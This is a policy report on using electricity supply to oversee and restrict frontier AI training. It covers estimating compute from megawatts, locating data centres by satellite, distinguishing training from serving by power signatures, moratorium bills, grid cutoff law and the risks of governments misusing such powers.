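The companies with these commitments ask governments for help with both electricity, as OpenAI did at FERC, and safety. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits, and government testing of models for national security risks. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. Two months later Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

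These requests are compatible. A company can want more computing for medicine or for serving customers and still want limits on the most dangerous research. A law that applied to every American developer would also remove the fear of losing customers to a domestic rival, which is probably the strongest commercial argument against pausing alone. But developers would still have to pay for the power they had committed to buy. Legislators should therefore expect them to favour limits that keep the data centres busy, and ask how much computing each proposal would leave unused.

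Anthropic's contract with Microsoft already lets it cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. To make slowing down somewhat easier, the two companies could add a clause that defers payments during a safety pause if the evaluators now working inside Anthropic confirm the reason for it. Microsoft would want a higher price in return, and the increase would show how much the option to pause costs Anthropic.

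## What electricity use reveals about AI development

Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, so they could confirm whether it had paused a training run. A rival developer or a foreign government would want evidence it could get without the company's permission. Electricity use is an obvious source, because a power supply large enough for a city is much harder to hide than software.

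Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing is a good target for oversight because outsiders can detect it, measure it and withhold it, and because only a few companies make the chips. Researchers call this approach compute governance. Power demand helps mainly with detection. A large data center needs a grid study before the utility will connect it, a substation, cooling equipment and, normally, an air permit for its diesel backup generators. Outsiders can often read the paperwork or see the equipment from above.

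### From megawatts to training runs

Two formulas connect a site's electricity to the AI it could train:

site power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design. Each chip draws 1.4 kW and has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 35 percent of that speed, a fraction called utilisation.

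100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days

A training run of 10^26 operations is a useful benchmark because a 2023 US executive order temporarily required companies to report runs above that size. Such a run would use about 111,000 MWh, which would cost about $11 million at an illustrative price of $100 per MWh.

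Estimates of an AI cluster's power use depend on what they include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Adding the allowances for other computing equipment and cooling in Epoch AI's *Methodology* would raise that to nearly 180 MW.

Newer chips change the answer much more. NVIDIA lists 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. But the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a power draw of 190 to 230 kW for a rack of 72. Adding a fifth for cooling brings that to about 3.5 kW per chip. At that more cautious figure, 40,000 Rubin chips need the same 140 MW as the 100,000 older ones.

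| On 140 MW, at 35 percent utilisation | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Operations per second per chip, 16-bit numbers | 1 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 33 days | 21 days |
| Operations per second per chip, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 17 days | 5 days |

Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit ones. Someone who knew only that a site drew 140 MW could not tell whether a training run there needed five days or 33. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator could hide, because the operator can also vary the energy it spends on each operation.

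Data centres differ in how much computing they get from each watt. Researchers compare sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's total speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, gets 1.1 million from 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese site has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing speed, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

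### Finding data centres from outside

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to estimate the power of the computers in AI data centres. Its researchers start with news reports, company statements and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside.

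Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. It usually has no such figure to check against. By its own analysis, about 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but some errors are much larger. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Many Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside to count.

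Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing when it launched in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 percent, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. The database concentrates on the biggest sites and omits many centres below 100 MW. One private group using public records and purchased images can therefore account for roughly half of the world's AI computing, and intelligence agencies can presumably account for more.

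Satellite images can help check companies' accounts of their data centres when those accounts are unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from April 2025, when the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said that its steel structures were complete, although an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Images alone reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the electricity they use, as Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in 2024.

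Images can also indicate whether a building is in use. Epoch AI noticed coloured smears on some cooling fans in an August 2026 picture of the Horinger site, which meant the fans were turning. But a turning fan does not show how hard the computers are working. Large AI sites use on average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, so an estimate that assumes full capacity will usually overstate how much computing a site did in a month.

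### How small a site could escape notice

An agreement to limit AI training would have to deal with sites that governments or companies wanted to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. It also includes estimates of how easily inspectors could find sites of different sizes. The last column below shows how long each site would take to reach the treaty's limit, using H100s with 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilisation.

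| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | Hard to hide | 4 hours |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | Probably findable | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | Unclear | 17 days |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | May be quite difficult | 24 weeks |

Power use is therefore a poor way to enforce the treaty's limit, because a site that inspectors might well miss could break it in under three weeks. The same site would need more than four years to reach 10^26, so detection by power suits a high limit much better. The treaty would also use sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, and would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities.

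Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar estimate using a different method. They rely on a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site usually has large cooling towers or water chillers that look out of place beside a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and four missed sites is a very small sample.

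Their threshold is also already becoming less useful, because they set it in H100-equivalents while the images show heat. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100-equivalents of Rubin chips would draw only about 4 MW, less than half the smallest size the program could reliably detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which halves the power needed for a given run roughly every eighteen months.

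Electricity records would be of limited help in identifying smaller AI data centres. A data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but could not tell from it that the customer was an AI developer.

A developer can also divide one training run between sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centres, according to the company's 2023 report on Gemini. Ten linked sites of 14 MW could in principle match the 140 MW example, with some loss of speed while they exchange results. No single site's records would show the total, so inspectors would have to know that the ten sites were linked.

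When a data center generates all its power on site, no utility has a record of its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could secretly power a very large cluster this way. A private company would have more trouble hiding its power supply, since gas turbines need air permits and have exhaust stacks that are visible from above.

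It took both permits and aerial photographs to expose a discrepancy at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but the photographs, taken in spring 2025, showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12.

### Telling training from serving

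A developer that paused training could use the freed chips to serve customers, and the site's monthly electricity use might hardly change. A government that could read every electricity bill would therefore have almost no chance of confirming a pause at a known site, though it would have a good chance of finding a secret gigawatt site.

Finer measurements of electricity use might better distinguish training from serving. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that, over a day, training draws power steadily, like a factory, while power use for serving rises and falls with people's habits. But a company could make serving look steady too, by taking customers in many time zones or filling quiet hours with other work. The difference is clearer over seconds. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again. According to *EasyRider*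 (2026), large clusters can drop 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second while it ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of program. Their method used five seconds of data to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It requires a probe beside the chip, which the operator would have to allow.

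A meter outside the building would be easier to protect from tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that took at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method found at least 96 percent of runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples without a large training run. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record a total every fifteen minutes or every hour, would miss the pattern in power use.

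The result comes from simulated data, and one assumption looks doubtful. The simulation assumes that power use is irregular when a model is serving customers' requests, and it identifies training by cycles lasting between about two-thirds of a second and two seconds. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) examined only a few measured power traces, but found a regular pulse about every 0.75 seconds in serving, while the training runs repeated every 10 to 13 seconds. If large sites behave the same way, a meter set up like the simulated one could mistake serving for training and miss the training itself.

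### How contracts expose a project or hide it

Power deals create many of the public records that researchers use. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes three people spending most of a summer on zoning requests, county meetings, local news and presentations to investors. Some deals reveal much more than others.

A request to connect to the grid is usually the most informative, because engineers need to know a connection's location and size to study it. The public record of the Susquehanna dispute gave the data centre's limit in megawatts and described the hours when it drew from the grid by mistake. Twenty-year power purchase agreements (PPAs) reveal less about computing. Meta's purchase of clean-energy credits from Clinton and Google's purchase of 2,700 MW from no particular plant do not show where either company's chips are. Both purchases show that the company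 expects to need a great deal of power, which its investors already knew.

Utility filings sometimes reveal a data centre's approximate electricity demand even when the utility redacts the figure. Entergy withheld the demand of Meta's Louisiana data centre, but had to tell the state that its three gas plants would total 2,262 MW. If all of that capacity were for Meta and included a 20 percent reserve, the site would draw about 1,900 MW. The real figure could be lower if the plants also serve other customers, or higher if Entergy buys power elsewhere, but a rough estimate is enough for a regulator trying to detect a large training site.

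AI developers can use shell companies to keep their names off power contracts, but it is harder to hide a data centre. Entergy's contract was with Laidley, a company owned by Meta, and a reader who did not know about the ownership would have learned little from the signature. Epoch AI found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, by searching satellite images for freshly cleared land, then confirmed they were Amazon's by comparing them with Amazon buildings in Indiana.

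The company using the chips is harder to identify, because it may not own the building or pay the electricity bill. Anthropic rents 325,000 chips from SpaceX. The utility's records would show SpaceX's consumption, and outsiders know about Anthropic's part from financial disclosures and press reports. Epoch AI says that the division of a site between tenants is often secret. Verifying an agreement that limited each developer's training would require rental contracts as well as meter readings.

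Using electricity records for oversight would also give utilities a new conflict of interest. If a government asked Entergy to report suspicious changes in Meta's demand, it would be relying on a company whose profits depend on keeping Meta as a customer. Regional grid operators such as PJM would be more reliable sources, since they own no plants and need accurate figures to prevent blackouts. But PJM has less data on what happens behind a customer's own meter and none on sites that never connect to the grid.

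## Attaching AI rules to power supply, and cutting it off

A government that can find the largest data centres could use their need for electricity to influence what developers do inside them. It could offer land, permits or cheap power only to developers that accept rules about their AI. It could also block new data centres until companies meet certain standards, or have a grid operator cut off a site already running. Governments have tried versions of each, but usually to protect the grid, household bills or a domestic industry rather than because of what the AI might do.

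### Conditions on land, connections and prices

President Biden made the most direct attempt to trade power for AI safety, six days before leaving office. The order of 14 January 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on their own land. Developers would compete to lease them for data centres able to train models as good as the best of the day. As far as the law and the public interest allowed, the leases would require a developer to:

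- follow government security standards, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run);
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models, to help it assess the serious risks of any model developed or run at the site;
- report who had financed the site, and limit the role of investors the departments considered a security risk;
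- buy enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour, and pay all the costs.

Applicants also had to describe the training they planned. But the order did not require a developer to delay or withhold a model that did badly in the tests.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the departments' deadline for choosing winners. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land and adds loans, grants and tax incentives, but it has no terms on testing models or securing their weights. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because a president cannot normally cancel a contract just by revoking the order behind it.

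Conditions like these bind only developers who want what the government is offering, and a company that dislikes them can build on private land. But if, as assumed earlier, the chips for a gigawatt lose about $16 million in value a day, a federal site that is ready ninety days sooner saves a developer about $1.5 billion. That should be enough to get developers to agree to some demanding conditions.

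Ireland attaches its conditions to the grid connection. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the CRU, the Irish energy regulator. For several years the regulator's criteria amounted to a moratorium in practice, according to the law firm William Fry. Under the policy that replaced them in December 2025, a data centre that wants about 10 MW or more must provide nearby generation or storage to match the most it can draw from the grid. Within six years it must also match 80 percent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. If the data centre's generators perform badly, the grid operators will reduce the amount of power it may take, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

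A rule about AI could copy that last feature by reducing the permitted megawatts of a developer that refused an inspection. Ireland's conditions cover only electricity and emissions.

Some local governments in China tie the price of electricity to the chips a data centre uses. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Il Sole 24 Ore. The subsidies followed Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips, which use less electricity than the Chinese ones. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) adds that Beijing has also barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Similar conditions on AI safety would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can check the make of a chip in seconds, whereas checking whether a developer trains models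 safely takes expertise and access.

### The moratorium bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026. Unlike the Irish and Chinese measures, it treats the dangers of AI itself as a reason to stop building data centers.

The bill's pause would cover some sites below its 20 MW threshold. It would apply to a site of any size that is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The threshold applies only to other sites with the kind of equipment AI needs, such as liquid cooling or racks that can each take at least 20 kW. A rack of Nvidia's newest chips draws about ten times that.

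From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade one. Existing sites could keep running, so the bill would cap American computing rather than reduce it. Server racks count as part of the data centre, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade.

To end the pause, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- make the government review and approve AI products before their release;
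- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensure that later data centres don't raise bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and that nearby communities can reject them;
- expressly end the pause.

Much of this has little to do with dangerous models. If Congress agreed on safety reviews but not on how to share the wealth, it would have to amend the act before anyone could build again.

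The bill would also ban exports of American chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws on all these points, so the ban would at first apply to almost every country, including close allies.

The bill's reporting and inspection rules are its least noticed part but may be the most useful for oversight. The energy secretary would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's energy use, financing and agreements with utilities, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The reports would make public much of what Entergy and Meta have kept sealed in Louisiana. But the Department of Energy (DOE) is a poor choice of inspector because it lends money for reactors whose customers are AI developers. The bill sets no fines, although the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

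### State and local pauses, and the November elections

New York became the first state to pause large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July 2026. The order stops the state issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, with exemptions for those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, according to the law firm Foley (2026). It lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water and air, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

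*'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that legislators in fifteen states proposed moratoria, but only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor, and neither signed. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that incentives for data centres appeared in 11 percent of recent bills, down from 32 percent in the previous set.

Local governments have done more. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and chosen tighter control in 46. Boise, Idaho, approved a ban on new "mega data centers" a week after the election.

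These pauses are about electricity, water, noise and land. They will end when a city finishes its zoning rules or a state finishes its study, whether or not AI has become any safer.

The elections made a national pause more likely, but still a long way off. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 61 supporters of a ban or moratorium at some level of government among 393 winners of congressional races. Only 57 of them won House seats, and a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House. Frank Pallone, who is likely to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee from January, wants guardrails on AI or a halt to construction (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The committee's current Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*). The sponsors will have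 to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

Pallone's position may be more useful than the bill, because a committee chairman who threatens a pause can bargain for a safety law without imposing the pause. There is more agreement on costs. *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity they use.

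Governors could act sooner. Data Center Watch found that 12 of 34 newly elected governors supported a ban or moratorium, and a governor can often work through state agencies, as Hochul did.

### Who can cut off a data centre

The best-known law on cutting off large customers is Senate Bill 6, which the Texas Legislature passed in May 2025. It followed a 2021 winter freeze in which millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law covers several kinds of cut, all involving ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid.

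| Customers | When ERCOT can act | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sites connected to high-voltage lines after 2025, except critical ones | When there isn't enough power for everyone | None fixed in the law |
| New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more whose backup generators can carry half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come |
| Volunteers of 75 MW or more, which ERCOT pays to reduce demand | When it expects an emergency | At least 24 hours |

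Local utilities carry out the compulsory cuts, and in the worst emergencies they must do so within minutes, because a grid that stays short of power can collapse. High-voltage customers must install any equipment needed for these cuts before they connect, so the means of switching off a new Texas data centre will be in place from the start.

Grid operators have narrow legal grounds for cutting power. ERCOT can do so only when electricity is short, or about to be, so it could not cut off a developer for training a dangerous model when supply was adequate. The service PJM plans for customers that accept early cuts has the same limit. In Ireland the grid company can order its largest customers to reduce demand in an emergency, but data centres that meet the new generation rules are exempt.

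The Texas law also lets a site with backup generators run them instead of reducing its demand, so its computers could keep working during a power cut. An order meant to stop training would have to cover the generators as well.

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a one-day power outage would delay the work by little more than a day. Only a lasting cut would stop a training run, and cutting power to one building would not affect copies of a finished model that the company already keeps in other buildings.

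### Whether an electricity regulator could act on AI safety

The Federal Power Act requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to ensure that rates and terms are just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. State laws place similar duties on local utilities, which usually must also serve anyone in their area who pays and meets the technical rules. A utility may treat customers differently if they cost different amounts to serve or use the grid in different ways. Those differences may not distinguish a data centre training a dangerous model from one training a harmless model, since both can draw the same power.

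The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the commission, FERC's predecessor, to ban racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated. The court ruled that the commission's duty to the public interest concerned the supply of energy at fair prices, not the public's welfare in general. The commission could stop companies from passing the costs of discrimination on to customers, but it could not ban the discrimination itself. By the same reasoning, AI safety is very probably outside FERC's powers.

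FERC has also been wary of much milder distinctions between customers. It saw possible discrimination in PJM's plan to cut power first to large customers that had brought no new plants, even though that plan concerned reliability. In Texas, the state commission can reject a new data centre's deal to take power directly from an existing plant, or attach conditions to it, but only to keep the system reliable. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead.

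The 1976 ruling still lets regulators consider a developer's AI risks where they affect costs. A government might ban a developer's models, which would leave the plants built for that developer without a customer. A state commission could reasonably ask a developer facing that risk for more collateral. This would make risky AI slightly more expensive to power, but it would not stop anyone from developing it.

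A utility would need an instruction from lawmakers to refuse service on safety grounds. British Columbia offers a precedent, though the province's aim was to save power for other customers. In December 2022 the cabinet used its power under provincial law to order the regulator to excuse the public utility from connecting new cryptocurrency mines for eighteen months. A timber company that wanted to run mines sued, and a court upheld the order in 2024.

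An American statute would also have to specify who decides whether a model broke the rules, because utility commissions employ engineers and accountants, not people who test AI. An AI regulator could make that decision and a court could review it, so the grid operator would only have to carry out the order to cut power.

### Generating power on site

No utility can cut off a developer that has its own gas plant. Such a developer must build 30 to 70 percent extra capacity, but the expense is not much of a deterrent. At about $1.4 billion per gigawatt, the price of Entergy's first three plants for Meta, the extra capacity for a one-gigawatt site would cost between $0.4 billion and $1 billion, compared with about $30 billion for the computing equipment. The scarcity of gas turbines is a bigger obstacle than their price.

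Some lawmakers want to make it easier to supply power off the grid. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that frees off-grid suppliers from most utility regulation, and Senator Tom Cotton proposed a similar federal exemption in January 2026. If such laws spread, a rule that works only through utilities will miss data centres that have arranged off-grid power. Developers would also have another reason to leave the grid if a state threatened to cut off data centres for safety reasons.

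Rules can still reach an off-grid site if they apply to the data centre instead of its grid connection. New York's pause works through environmental permits, and both it and the Sanders bill count the megawatts a data centre can use, whoever supplies them. Ireland's government opposes off-grid data centres powered mainly by fossil fuels. Gas plants also need pipelines and air permits. A developer that builds its own reactor would avoid the state commission but need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the DOE.

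### Moving to another country

Most politicians who oppose a moratorium say it would help China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Trump's interior secretary that a pause would mean waving a "surrender flag". The bill's sponsors respond by pointing to the export ban, which will stop a global race, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026).

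The export ban would work well against developers who might otherwise take American chips to the Gulf or Malaysia, but poorly against China, which already makes its own chips and would not have to pause. Among its reasons for acting, the bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown. Both had said they would want other countries to slow down too, but the bill's pause would start whether or not those countries did.

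The objection is weaker against a short pause, because American developers would keep all their existing computing capacity and Chinese chips still do less computing per watt. It is also weaker against cutting off one site, because the rest of the industry would keep running.

### Stopping training without stopping everything else

Large data centres usually do several kinds of work. One that trains a new model may also run existing models for hospitals, banks and schools, and cutting its power would stop all of that work. New York's exemption for medical care works for a building that mainly serves hospitals, but not for a cloud company's site where a hospital is one customer among thousands.

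A partial cut would be gentler. Research accounted for about four-fifths of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If a site's electricity were split the same way, an order to cut its power by 80 percent would leave enough to serve customers. But the company would choose what to switch off, and it might keep the training run and drop some customers instead. Checking would require inspectors inside the site or fast power meters that can distinguish training from other work.

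Suddenly cutting off a gigawatt of power would also disturb the grid, so unless the danger is immediate, an order should set a schedule for reducing power over several hours. This would give hospitals time to move their software elsewhere.

### Misuse by governments

A government that can cut off an AI company's power for safety reasons can also threaten to do so for other reasons. Under Biden's order, the leases that required safety evaluations would also have required developers to give the government access to their models for national-security work, at or below market prices. Both demands were defensible, but a company that objected to the national-security one could have lost its site.

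The danger is greater now that the president can probably dismiss members of independent commissions at will. A president could press FERC to use a technical rule against a company that had criticised the administration, and a private threat might be enough, without any order. A company whose computers run on a public grid is more vulnerable than most, because a day without power costs it so much.

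Limiting the grounds for cutting off electricity, as Texas does, is a good protection. ERCOT can't easily invent a shortage, because prices and reserves are public. Cutoffs for AI safety would depend on much less visible evidence, so they would need published reasons, a short time limit and a quick appeal to a court. Those steps take days, which is too slow if a model is already doing damage. A law could allow an emergency cutoff first and a hearing within, say, 72 hours, but that would give a government up to three days to misuse the authority.

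### When the government depends on the customer

A state that has built its power system around one AI developer may be unable to risk a confrontation with it. If Meta stopped paying for Entergy Louisiana's first three gas plants, paying them off would cost about $107 million a year, or $97 for each of the utility's 1.1 million customers if they shared it equally. For all ten planned plants, it would cost about $540 million a year, or nearly $490 each. A governor who threatened to cut off Meta's power over a dangerous model would also risk raising voters' bills.

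The contract determines who would pay during a cut. If it treats a government order as an event beyond the customer's control, Meta might stop paying the minimum charge when the state cuts its power. The terms are sealed, so the public can't tell whether the contract does this. A commission could prevent a lapse in payment by requiring customers to keep making minimum payments during any cut their own conduct caused.

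The recent local votes fit this pattern, though they are too few to prove it. Boise had no applications for mega data centres when it banned them, so the city gave up almost nothing. Memphis already has SpaceX's data centres, and its council split six to six on an eighteen-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause by seven votes to five.

Local governments can therefore refuse data centres most easily before they are built, when the developer can still go elsewhere and the town does not yet rely on the taxes. Once a site is running, a federal agency would be better placed to act, because no single customer matters as much to the whole country as Meta does to Louisiana. But federal agencies are not entirely free of the problem, since the DOE's loan for restarting the Crane reactor depends on Microsoft's payments.

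### Power compared with chips and cloud companies

A government could withhold electricity from an AI developer. The main alternatives are to withhold chips or access to the cloud companies that rent them out.

| | Chips | Cloud companies | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | A few designers, and one dominant manufacturer in Taiwan | A few very large companies | About 3,000 American utilities, but usually only one for each site |
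| Speed | Months or years, because chips already sold keep working | Minutes | Minutes for a site on the grid, if its generators stop too |
| Smallest target | One buyer | One customer or one training run | One building |
| Main way round it | Smuggling, or home-made chips | Owning the data centre | Generating power on site |

Restricting chips is the best way to limit how much computing a country or company can have in future, because so few firms make the advanced ones. But cheap electricity can partly undo the limit. Epoch AI's estimates for two large sites imply that one in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips needs about 2.4 times as much power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 for the same computing. If local officials halve the price of electricity, the site's bill is only about 1.2 times as high. American export controls made Chinese developers less efficient, and Chinese subsidies now pay for some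 of the extra electricity cost, but they can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Cloud companies offer the most precise control. Microsoft or Amazon could suspend one customer's training run without interrupting hospital software. But they have invested in the developers they would have to police, and would lose revenue by acting. They also have no control over Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have their own data centres.

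A power cut works without the developer or cloud company cooperating, even on chips sold years ago, so it is useful as a last resort, though not as an everyday tool. A regulator could first order the developer or its cloud company to stop a particular run, and turn to the grid operator only if they refused. For that threat to be credible, a law would have to authorise the cut in advance, cover the site's own generators, and set out who pays the utility while the computers are off.
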